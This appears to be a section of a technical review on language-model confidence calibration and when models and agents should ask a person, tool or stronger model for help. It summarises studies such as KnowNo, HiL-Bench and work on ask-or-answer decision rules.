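Liu and colleagues trained several models on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. The table gives averages over all ten. Faithfulness ranges from 0 to 1, and the Brier score compares the models' consistency with the grades.

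| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The faithfulness learned on one dataset carried over to the other nine, and training on mathematics problems or on unanswerable questions worked nearly as well. Qwen improved greatly with the multiplier but not without it. For Llama, the multiplier improved faithfulness but led to a worse Brier score than ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the same reward without the multiplier. A faithful confidence score gives the user the information that repeated sampling would provide, but requires only one response. It shares the main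 weakness of sampling, since it will be high whenever the model repeats the same mistake.

### What trained confidence tracks

Training for accuracy can have the same result. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would choose the right option. This probability is P(IK), and the goal is capability calibration. The multiple-choice questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different topics than the training questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a 0.04 correlation with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, though part of that increase may come from reading the confidence with a probe instead of asking for it in words.

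Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the right option. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probability is and doesn't depend on which option is right:

consistency = 1 − H / ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and each of the others 0.02. Its consistency is 0.79. Its accuracy is 0.94 if the favoured option is right and 0.02 if it is wrong.

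On new arithmetic topics, which closely resembled the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On new medical topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The confidence was far too high on many medical questions that the model almost always got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

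The same pattern appeared when Yax and colleagues tested each model on every dataset. Models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but switched to tracking consistency on science and medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency. Models learned to track consistency early in training, and this skill transferred everywhere, whereas they learned to track accuracy later and only on questions close to the training data.

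This helps explain why training often transfers as well as it does. A capable model is usually right when it is consistent, so consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy on unfamiliar topics. This may account for some of the transfer that Kapoor and colleagues found, although their models judged a finished answer and so had more information to use. The evidence from Yax and colleagues is limited to fairly small models that answered factual questions without reasoning.

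True and false beliefs can produce the same internal signals in a model, and a confidence score that tracks the consistency of its answers will be high for both. Training on graded answers can teach a model which mistakes it tends to repeat, but mainly on topics close to those answers. On other topics, trained confidence misses much the same errors as semantic entropy, and a low ECE on the training topics doesn't rule this out. To catch these confident errors, a developer has to grade answers on the topics people will use the model for, or check the model's answers against a source that doesn't contain the same mistakes.

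## Deciding when to ask for help: what confidence settles and what it leaves open

Calibration is a property of forecasts, which researchers test by comparing confidence scores with outcomes. A help request is an action, in which a model requests information or an answer from a person, a tool or another model. Its value depends on how much the help improves the result and how much time, money or effort it takes. Good calibration is therefore not necessary for well-timed requests, and even perfect calibration is not sufficient.

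Abstention, like a help request, is an action that can depend on confidence. It can prevent a mistake, but it obtains no new information and leaves the user without an answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as refusing to answer, and argues that it should lead to a further step, such as asking the user for more information or looking something up.

### When asking is better than answering

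Suppose now that a right final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The model has a probability p of being right on its own, the helper has a probability a of being right, and asking costs c points. Answering alone has an expected score of p, and asking has an expected score of a − c. The model should therefore ask when

a − c > p

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (*Act or Escalate?*, 2026) derive a special case of this rule for an agent that either acts on its own decision or passes the decision to a person. They assume the person is always right, so a = 1, and c is the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

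Suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy questions, with p = 0.95, and hard questions, with p = 0.45. The helper is right 95% of the time on both, and each request carries a penalty of 0.10, so asking has an expected value of 0.85. The table compares five models that differ only in the confidence they report and how they use it.

| Model | Confidence (easy, hard) | ECE | Asks on | Average score |
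|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks, whatever its confidence | 0.95, 0.45 | 0 | Nothing | 0.70 |
| Calibrated, same confidence throughout | 0.70, 0.70 | 0 | Everything | 0.85 |
| Calibrated, tells the halves apart | 0.95, 0.45 | 0 | Hard questions | 0.90 |
| Overconfident, same confidence throughout | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.20 | Nothing | 0.70 |
| Overconfident, tells the halves apart | 0.99, 0.80 | 0.20 | Hard questions | 0.90 |

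The model that reports 0.70 throughout loses points by asking for help on easy questions that it would get right just as often alone. The model that reports 0.90 throughout never asks, because 0.90 is above 0.85, and so loses 0.15 points per question. The last model has the same ECE but makes all the right decisions, because its confidence is on the correct side of 0.85 for both kinds of question.

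Miscalibration is therefore harmful only when it moves confidence across the threshold. If the fourth model had reported 0.80 instead of 0.90, it would still have asked for help, so the error would have made no difference. Over many questions with varied values of p, a larger bias moves confidence across the threshold more often. This fits a theorem by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, in which the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in confidence.

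A model may also estimate p well and not use the estimate. For each of eight models, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the model's estimate of its own accuracy and the accuracy at which it switches from asking a person to acting alone. The two were largely unrelated. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it switched to acting alone at about 53%, which is far too low for a cost ratio of four. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the ask-or-answer rule with a fee and a waiting cost, and found that models don't follow it either.

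### What the rule needs besides confidence

If a and c are the same for every question, a single confidence threshold is enough. They usually vary, so the question the model is least confident about may be a poor one to ask about. Suppose again that asking carries a penalty of 0.10 points. On an obscure question where the model and the helper are both 30% likely to be right, asking loses 0.10 points. On a question where the model is 80% likely to be right and the helper 99%, asking gains 0.09 points. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the model would ask about the first question and not the second, which is the wrong decision in both cases.

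In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between classical abstention and "learning to defer". In the classical rule, from 1970, the threshold depends only on the penalty for abstaining. Learning to defer uses examples of the helper's answers as well as the model's. It trains the model and the decision rule together to minimize the model's losses on the questions it keeps, plus the helper's losses and the penalty for asking on the questions it hands over.

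Asking for help can use time and attention as well as money. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that work for one person and each lack a piece of information. For example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, while another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The model assigns separate penalties to delay, searching, interrupting the person and the time the person takes to answer.

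At each step, an agent can search past records, ask, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing information. Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because it becomes more likely that the records don't contain the answer. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search finds the answer half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The second has a 21% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 14% chance if both fail. An agent with plenty of other work may do better by asking early, since the person can reply while the work continues. Two equally unsure agents may therefore need to act differently, depending on how much other work they have.

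Several agents may also have to share one person's attention. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each agent separately is always optimal, because one agent's question can delay the answer to another's. In 864 simulated cases, their coordinated policy reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for deciding when to ask. They assume that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know how likely they are to find something by searching, so the reduction may be smaller in practice.

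Asking can also affect later steps. An agent about to delete files benefits more from asking before the deletion than after it. Lin and colleagues point out that two half-finished tasks can have the same risk of failure even though a quick question would save one and nothing would save the other. An agent that asks whenever the risk is high would treat both tasks the same way. That rule is best only if the benefit of asking always rises with the risk.

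Calibrated confidence in each step also doesn't determine p for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and its 95% confidence in each step is calibrated. If its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps right in 36% of runs. If its errors all fall in the same few runs, it can get all 20 right in up to 95% of runs.

### Matching the help to the uncertainty

A generally accurate helper can still be the wrong one to ask about a particular problem, so the table lists the most suitable help for three common ones.

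| Problem | Example | Useful help | Help that is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Put the bowl in the microwave", when there are two bowls | The user | A search engine |
| Missing fact | The opening date of a small museum | A reliable source | A user who doesn't know either |
| Hard problem | A program that the model can't get to work | A stronger model or an expert | A clearer wording of the same request |

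A confidence score doesn't distinguish these problems, since an ambiguous request and a missing fact can lower it equally.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer, by summing over the possible meanings d of a question q:

P(answer | q) = Σ P(answer | d) × P(d | q)

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* gives the example "Where does the new fallout game take place?", which has no definite answer until someone specifies which game in the *Fallout* series is meant. Its experiments had Google's PaLM model write a specific version of the question before answering it, and sampled the model's output repeatedly. The paper concludes that a model's answer probabilities help somewhat in detecting missing knowledge but cannot detect ambiguity. Agreement between samples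 was a better guide to which answers to trust, especially for ambiguous questions.

Detecting ambiguity was much harder. In a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous, the best method classified 58% correctly, five percentage points better than labelling every question ambiguous. Cole and colleagues suggest that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous, which would make the labels uncertain. PaLM is an old model, so newer ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that a low confidence score is enough to route a question to the right helper.

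Once an agent has decided to ask the user, it still has to choose a question. One method that Lin and colleagues describe picks the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy over what the user might want, and asks it only if that reduction is worth the interruption. But an agent that chooses by entropy alone can end up asking a trivial question. An agent booking a train might be unsure which of eight seats the user prefers (3 bits of entropy) and which of two days the user wants to travel (1 bit). The day matters more, so the agent has to weight each uncertainty by its effect on the result.

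### KnowNo: asking when more than one action remains

KnowNo is a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed it to reach a chosen success rate with as little human help as possible. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of what the robot sees, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
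2. The model chooses among the five letters, and the probabilities of those letters become the options' scores.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

In an example from Ren and colleagues, a user asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. Microwaving the plastic bowl scores 0.44 and microwaving the metal bowl 0.41, while two actions involving waste bins score 0.08 and 0.03. Only the two microwave options are above the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asks which bowl the user means.

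The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of options with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example scenarios, have a person mark the correct option in each, and record the score the model gave it. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method uses the 341st highest of these scores as the threshold. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct option is equally likely to have any rank among the 401 scores. The chance that this score reaches the threshold is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

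This basic guarantee holds on average over all the example sets one might have collected. Ren and colleagues use a slightly lower threshold, which keeps more options, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the set they actually have.

For tasks with several steps, the threshold is based on the lowest score that any correct action received in each example task. It keeps all the correct actions of a new task with the chosen probability. This does not require the steps to be independent, and they are not, because each action changes what the robot faces next.

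The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence. Poor scores produce larger sets of options and therefore more questions, but the success rate holds. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the correct plan was available in 87% of scenarios with both Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 had a strong bias towards options D and E. The help rate was higher with GPT-3.5, at 86% compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

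Several conditions limit what the guarantee covers:

- **Correct help.** The person must choose the right option whenever the set contains it.
- **Planning only.** The text must describe the objects correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. In the kitchen test with PaLM 2, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, although 87% of the plans were right.
- **Similar scenarios.** New scenarios must come from the same source as the examples. A kitchen with different objects may not qualify.
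- **An overall average.** A robot that succeeds in 85% of all scenarios and asks for help in 67% acts alone in the other 33%. If all its failures happened when it acted alone, it would be wrong in 45% of those cases.

KnowNo's rule for asking also differs from a confidence threshold. With a cut-off of 0.21, a robot with scores of 0.70 and 0.25 for its top two options would ask for help because both scores exceed the cut-off. A robot with scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 would act alone because only one does, even though its confidence is only 0.30. *Careful Judge* (2026) avoids this mismatch by building its set from confidence. If confidence is above the threshold, the set contains only the model's decision. Otherwise, the set contains every possible decision, and a person reviews the case.

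The user of KnowNo sets a target success rate, and the robot asks for help as often as that rate requires. In a test with a 75% target, a robot arm sorted three toy food items by a person's preferences. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method, which adds options until their total probability is high enough, was less efficient, asking at 72% of the steps for the same rate of correct plans. Whether asking in 92% of trials is acceptable depends on how much the person minds the interruptions, which KnowNo does not measure.

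### The Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent

KnowNo has one kind of helper. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024), in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, arrange several in order of cost:

1. The model answers from its own knowledge, and the program computes an uncertainty score.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the model uses a search tool and answers again.
3. If the new answer is also too uncertain, the agent asks a person.

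They run the model on up to 570 practice questions, keep those it answers correctly, and set the threshold at the uncertainty score that, usually, 90% of these answers fall below. About one right answer in ten will then trigger an unnecessary search. The threshold doesn't control how many wrong answers the model gives without searching, so the method has no counterpart to KnowNo's guarantee.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 on three sets of questions, with the number of tool calls in brackets. ReAct, a common agent design, here used tools on every question.

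| | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 34.8% | 57.6% | 69.0% |
| Majority vote over samples | 39.4% | 58.5% | 70.0% |
| ReAct | 32.0% (2,114) | 55.5% (709) | 55.8% (1,824) |
| Uncertainty-aware agent, tool only | 38.2% (403) | 65.5% (134) | 69.8% (662) |
| Same, with a fallback to the first answer | 39.2% (403) | 66.4% (134) | 71.4% (662) |
| Tool, then person | 41.4% (403) | 67.5% (134) | 75.8% (662) |

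Using tools on every question made the model less accurate on all three datasets. Using them only for uncertain answers improved accuracy and reduced the number of calls by at least 60%. We would expect this under the ask-or-answer rule if the tool is worse than the model on most questions but better on those where the model is unsure. On HotpotQA and MMLU, however, most of the gain doesn't depend on tools, since a majority vote over several samples did about as well.

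The fallback matters because the search sometimes ends without an answer, and the agent then does better to return to its first one. With the fallback, the method raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on MMLU from 64.7% to 69.8%, but without it, accuracy fell to 56.7%.

The last row of the table is a best case. Han and colleagues simulated the person by supplying the correct answer, so a was 1, and the accuracy figures leave out the cost of the person's time. They also used the same threshold for accepting the model's own answer and an answer after a search. Under the rule a − c > p, the two thresholds should differ, because a person usually costs far more than a search and may be more accurate.

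Ignoring the number of tool calls also affects how they compare confidence measures. They call stated confidence unreliable, partly because accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 34.4% when they set its threshold at 0.9. But at a threshold of 0.3, accuracy reached 37.4% with only 69 tool calls. Their own confidence score reached 38.2% with 403 calls, or four more right answers out of 500 for 334 more calls. If keeping calls low is important, stated confidence was the better choice in this test.

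### Handing over in the middle of an answer

Both of these designs wait for a complete answer or plan before deciding. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, instead lets a small model hand a question to a larger one partway through its answer, which saves the cost of finishing an answer that is likely to be wrong. The procedure repeats for each token:

1. The small model writes a token, and the program records a signal such as the entropy of the token probabilities.
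2. The program updates B, the probability that the finished answer will be right. It does this by comparing how common such a signal was in earlier right and wrong answers.
3. If B is below the threshold for that point in the answer, the larger model takes over and receives the question along with the text so far. Otherwise the small model continues.

If B starts at 0.60, for example, the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. Suppose the next two signals are each twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. Each signal halves the odds, so after both, the odds are 0.375 to 1 and B is 0.27. This calculation assumes the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. Real tokens are not, so Shaikh recommends a trained predictor in practice.

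Let q be the larger model's accuracy, γ the cost of handing over and L the cost of a wrong final answer. Once the small model has finished, keeping its answer has an expected cost of (1 − B)L, and handing over has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is cheaper when

B < q − γ/L

This is the ask-or-answer rule with the helper's accuracy q in place of a and γ/L in place of c. When q = 0.90, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the final threshold is 0.75.

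The best threshold for handing over can be much lower partway through an answer than at the end, because continuing takes only a little computation and provides more evidence about whether the answer will be right. In a simulation with 40-token answers, the best thresholds rose only from 0.02 to 0.08 before jumping to 0.75 at the end. At a confidence of 0.30, it was therefore better to continue halfway through but to hand over at the end.

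Shaikh also bounds the cost of acting on an inaccurate estimate, B̂, instead of B. If the threshold is the point at which finishing the answer and handing over cost the same, then

extra cost ≤ L × average of |B − B̂|

The two values lead to different decisions only if they lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra loss from the wrong decision is then L times the distance from B to the threshold, and that distance is at most the distance from B to B̂.

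A low ECE doesn't guarantee that this bound is small. In the earlier example, the calibrated model that reports 0.70 for every question has an ECE of 0. If the available signals can separate the easy questions from the hard ones, the true values of B are 0.95 and 0.45, so the average gap is 0.25. The actual loss is 0.05, the difference between scores of 0.90 and 0.85. The Brier score does reflect the problem, since it is 0.21 for this model and about 0.15 for one that reports the true values. Shaikh proves that the loss is at most L times the square root of the difference between these two Brier scores, and therefore recommends the Brier score as the main measure.

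The simulation doesn't fully support Shaikh's conclusion that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. Two rules used the same correct values of B, but one left out the benefit of waiting for more evidence. That rule handed over 68% of the questions and was right on 93.4%, while the best rule handed over 40% and was right on 96.0%. The average loss per question, counting both computation and mistakes, was 0.195 for the first rule and 0.151 for the best one, a difference due entirely to the decision rule.

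Confident mistakes were also a serious problem. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers produce the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model needed more help than the signals indicated, but the share of questions handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

The first test on real models used 257 short programming tasks and two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. A simple classifier estimated B from running averages of three token-level signals. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. Handing over early saves tokens, but the decision then relies on weaker evidence.

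The method reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens than waiting for the small model to finish each answer before deciding whether to hand the task to the larger one. It handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and used slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model alone. It still took more computation than the small model alone, because the larger model has almost five times as many parameters and so needs more computation per token. The test covered only one pair of models and one set of tasks, and it used a constant threshold instead of the changing thresholds from the theory.

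A single figure for the helper's accuracy can also mislead. In these results, the large model solved 96% of the tasks that the small model could already solve, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the small model failed. A developer who used the overall figure of 81% for q would greatly overestimate how many of the small model's failures the large model can correct.

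## How well models ask for help in tests

A model may ask for help at the wrong time because its confidence poorly predicts whether it will succeed, or because it makes a poor decision despite a good estimate. Researchers can tell these causes apart by measuring confidence separately from the decision, or by telling the model how likely it is to be right.

### Asking for hints on database queries

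In *I Need Help! Evaluating LLM's Ability to Ask for Users' Support*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) had models turn plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each question had a human-written hint, such as how to calculate a financial indicator from the values in the database. Giving GPT-4o the hint for every question raised its accuracy from 31% to 51%.

Wu and colleagues let a model decide whether to ask at three different points:

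1. **Direct Ask.** The model has seen only the question and a description of the database.
2. **Write then Ask.** It has also written a query.
3. **Execute then Ask.** It has also seen what the database returned for that query.

The prompt asks whether the model needs a hint, and the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" is its uncertainty score. Lowering a threshold on this score makes the model ask for more hints. At each threshold, Wu and colleagues compute two quantities:

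burden = share of questions on which the model asks

gain = accuracy with those hints − accuracy with no hints

They plot gain against burden and measure the area under the curve, scaled so that random asking scores 0.5. The highest possible score would be somewhat below 1. Giving hints on every question raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 17 percentage points. If hints never turn a right answer into a wrong one, a model that asked only when a hint would help would get the whole gain from 17% of the questions, for an area of about 0.91.

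| Model | Direct Ask | Write then Ask | Execute then Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-34B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Four of the seven models beat random asking only after they saw the database's response, and Llama 3 did not beat it even then. The best result, 0.66, is closer to random asking than to perfect asking. When the models instead stated their need for a hint as a number, six of the seven did worse, and GPT-4 Turbo fell below 0.5.

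The area depends only on the order of the scores, so it tests discrimination. It doesn't show whether a model left to itself would ask for too many hints or too few.

Wu and colleagues say their study differs from the calibration work of Xiao et al. (2022) and Kuhn et al. (2023) by looking at how models use support as well as how they detect uncertainty. Both affect how much a model gains from asking. After writing a query, GPT-3.5 was better than random at identifying the queries it had got wrong, but the hints corrected fewer of them, so its overall result was about the same as random asking. For example, a model that asks for 100 hints, 80 of them on wrong queries, would gain 24 right answers if the hints correct 30% of those queries. A model that asks for 100 hints, only 60 of them on wrong queries, would gain 30 if the hints correct half, even though it is worse at detecting its mistakes.

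### Newer models on incomplete tasks

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, ran a harder test on newer models. They took 300 database and programming tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, a task might be to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". An agent can fill each gap by asking a simulated person the right question, and must fill them all to complete the task. The table compares the share of tasks that agents completed when they were given all the information and when they could ask for what was missing.

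| | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Gaps filled | Programming, all information | Programming, must ask | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The completion rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because missing a single gap fails the task. An agent with a 61% chance of filling each gap would fill all four in a typical task only 14% of the time, if the gaps are independent. The share of gaps filled is therefore a fairer measure, but it is still low. The GPT models rarely asked questions and mostly acted on their own assumptions. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but only 36% of its questions there were relevant.

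Most gaps become visible only after the work starts. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the gaps when it had tools for inspecting and querying the database, and 11% when it didn't. Wu and colleagues also found that running the query first helped. A confidence score computed before the work starts would therefore not reflect most of these gaps.

### When the request is ambiguous

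*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle that a person and a model solve together. The person sees the target pattern and tells the model which of 24 similar pieces to place. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several pieces. The researchers recorded the model's choice and separately asked it for a probability for each piece.

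For GPT-4.1, these stated beliefs were much better calibrated than the token probabilities. The model chose the right piece 53% of the time. Its token probabilities gave an average confidence of 97% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44, while its stated beliefs gave 55% and 0.15. Yet the AUROC was almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.65, so the stated beliefs were hardly any better for deciding when to ask.

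For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the entropy of the stated beliefs predicted wrong choices with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. A rule that flagged every choice with above-median entropy would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong choices but also flag 41% to 48% of the right ones.

As instructions went from over-detailed to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77. Look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but entropy hardly changed. The model often switched its first choice to a single look-alike, with almost as much confidence as before, rather than spreading probability across the similar pieces. Semantic entropy has the same weakness when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

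The models also seldom acted on the uncertainty they did report. When they saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. All three were less likely to place a piece when entropy was high, but they still placed one on most of the turns where they were least certain.

Poelitz and colleagues then tested whether a warning from the model would help its human partner. For the comparison below, 167 people read recorded exchanges without seeing the model's board and decided whether to accept each placement. Only 36% of the placements were correct.

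| What the model's message contained | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| Plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Plus the description, with doubt expressed on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| Plus the description, with doubt expressed when entropy was high | 60% | 50% |

The third version requires knowing which placements are wrong, so no real system could use it. The last version could be used in practice, but it lowered acceptance of right placements more than of wrong ones, compared with the description alone. Neither change was statistically significant. Describing the piece was the safer choice because it let people check the placement against their own instruction.

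### Does confidence influence the decision?

A model's confidence can improve its requests for help only if it affects what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first recorded four models' confidence as they answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions without the option to abstain, then asked the same questions with that option. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. It had a 50% chance of abstaining when its confidence was about 77%.

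To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, which are the numbers passed between its layers. They averaged the activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference between the averages while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 28% of questions without any change, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

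The effect is large, but its interpretation is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining. The difference they added may therefore partly represent a preference for answering, which would change the abstention rate even if confidence played no part. The prediction from confidence recorded in advance avoids this problem but shows only a correlation.

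In a final test, the prompt told each model to answer if its confidence was above a threshold T and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for help. All four models used their confidence, but they followed the threshold imperfectly. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it asked half the time was roughly

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, with both in percent

When GPT-4o is 80% confident, it should start asking for help once the threshold passes 80%, but by this formula it already asked half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, and Kumaran and colleagues had to reword it before Gemma would ask.

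The confidence that models stated in words also predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for confidence based on token probabilities. Stated confidence predicted whether answers were right less well than token-based confidence did, so the models' decisions followed a partly misleading signal.

### Asking at a guaranteed loss

You et al. tested whether models weigh their confidence against the value of help, as the ask-or-answer rule requires. They gave 2,291 multiple-choice questions to seven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. A model could answer or consult an expert, and a right answer earned 1 point either way. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a waiting penalty (six values from 0 to 1.5 points), for a total of 54 combinations. They measured confidence with a separate prompt and calibrated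 it by temperature scaling, which gave an ECE between 0.018 and 0.059.

All seven models asked for help more often when their confidence was lower. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth, depending on the model, and on 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth.

The models responded far less to the rest of the rule. At the highest penalty for waiting, a right answer from the expert earned at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer without help earned 0. Asking was therefore certain to lose points, but the models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model. When help carried no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 6.

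Four of the models asked for help 12 to 14 percentage points more often when waiting carried a small penalty of 0.1 points, although the penalty should have made them ask less. Five models also asked more often when the prompt added only that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake. These models seem to have reacted more to the mention of waiting than to the penalty.

In a test with numbers alone, all seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. When given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, however, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they chose correctly 83% to 99.7% of the time. Their main difficulty was therefore working out the expected scores from the stated terms.

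Giving models a table of expected scores did not solve the problem on real questions. In a test of three models on science questions, the table lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points under the original settings. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect.

You et al. switched off reasoning in the seven models, which may have made the calculation harder. They also selected models that asked for help on 5% to 95% of questions when it was free, so the seven were not a random sample. But the problem also appeared in a wider test of 46 models, where 16 clearly asked for help on more than half the questions at the highest waiting cost.

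### Correcting the decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models a reliable estimate of their accuracy, to separate the decision to ask for help from the confidence signal. In tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, the prompt supplied a simple statistical rule and how often it was right. Models varied greatly, even within a family, in the accuracy at which they became more likely to act than to pass the decision to a person. This threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for a much larger Qwen3.5 model. For GPT-5-nano it was 91%, 38 percentage points higher than for GPT-5-mini. Llama 3.3 70B would have needed an accuracy above 100%.

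The researchers then told the models that a mistake carried four times the penalty of asking for help, which makes 75% the correct confidence threshold for acting. The table shows the share of correct decisions to act or ask.

| | No cost given | Cost given | More reasoning | Cost and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

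Both models did best with both the cost and more reasoning. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt and comparing the two expected costs. Its decisions were then almost always correct, including on a task left out of training.

Without the stated accuracy, the trained model made correct decisions only about 84% of the time across all penalty ratios, and 48% to 68% of the time when the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for asking. Training had taught the model to make the right decision from a given accuracy, but not to estimate that accuracy well. It still did the arithmetic correctly, using a made-up accuracy that was usually between 75% and 85%.

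You and colleagues trained three models to compare the expert's expected score with the model's original calibrated confidence. Their own method rewards the expected score and adds a penalty for changing the answers:

expected score = q × (value of asking) + (1 − q) × (original confidence)

Here q is a smooth approximation of the decision to ask, which training can adjust gradually. Regret is the number of points lost by choosing the worse action. Across the proposed method and two alternatives, training cut regret by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. Training also lowered regret for combinations of accuracy and cost not used in training.

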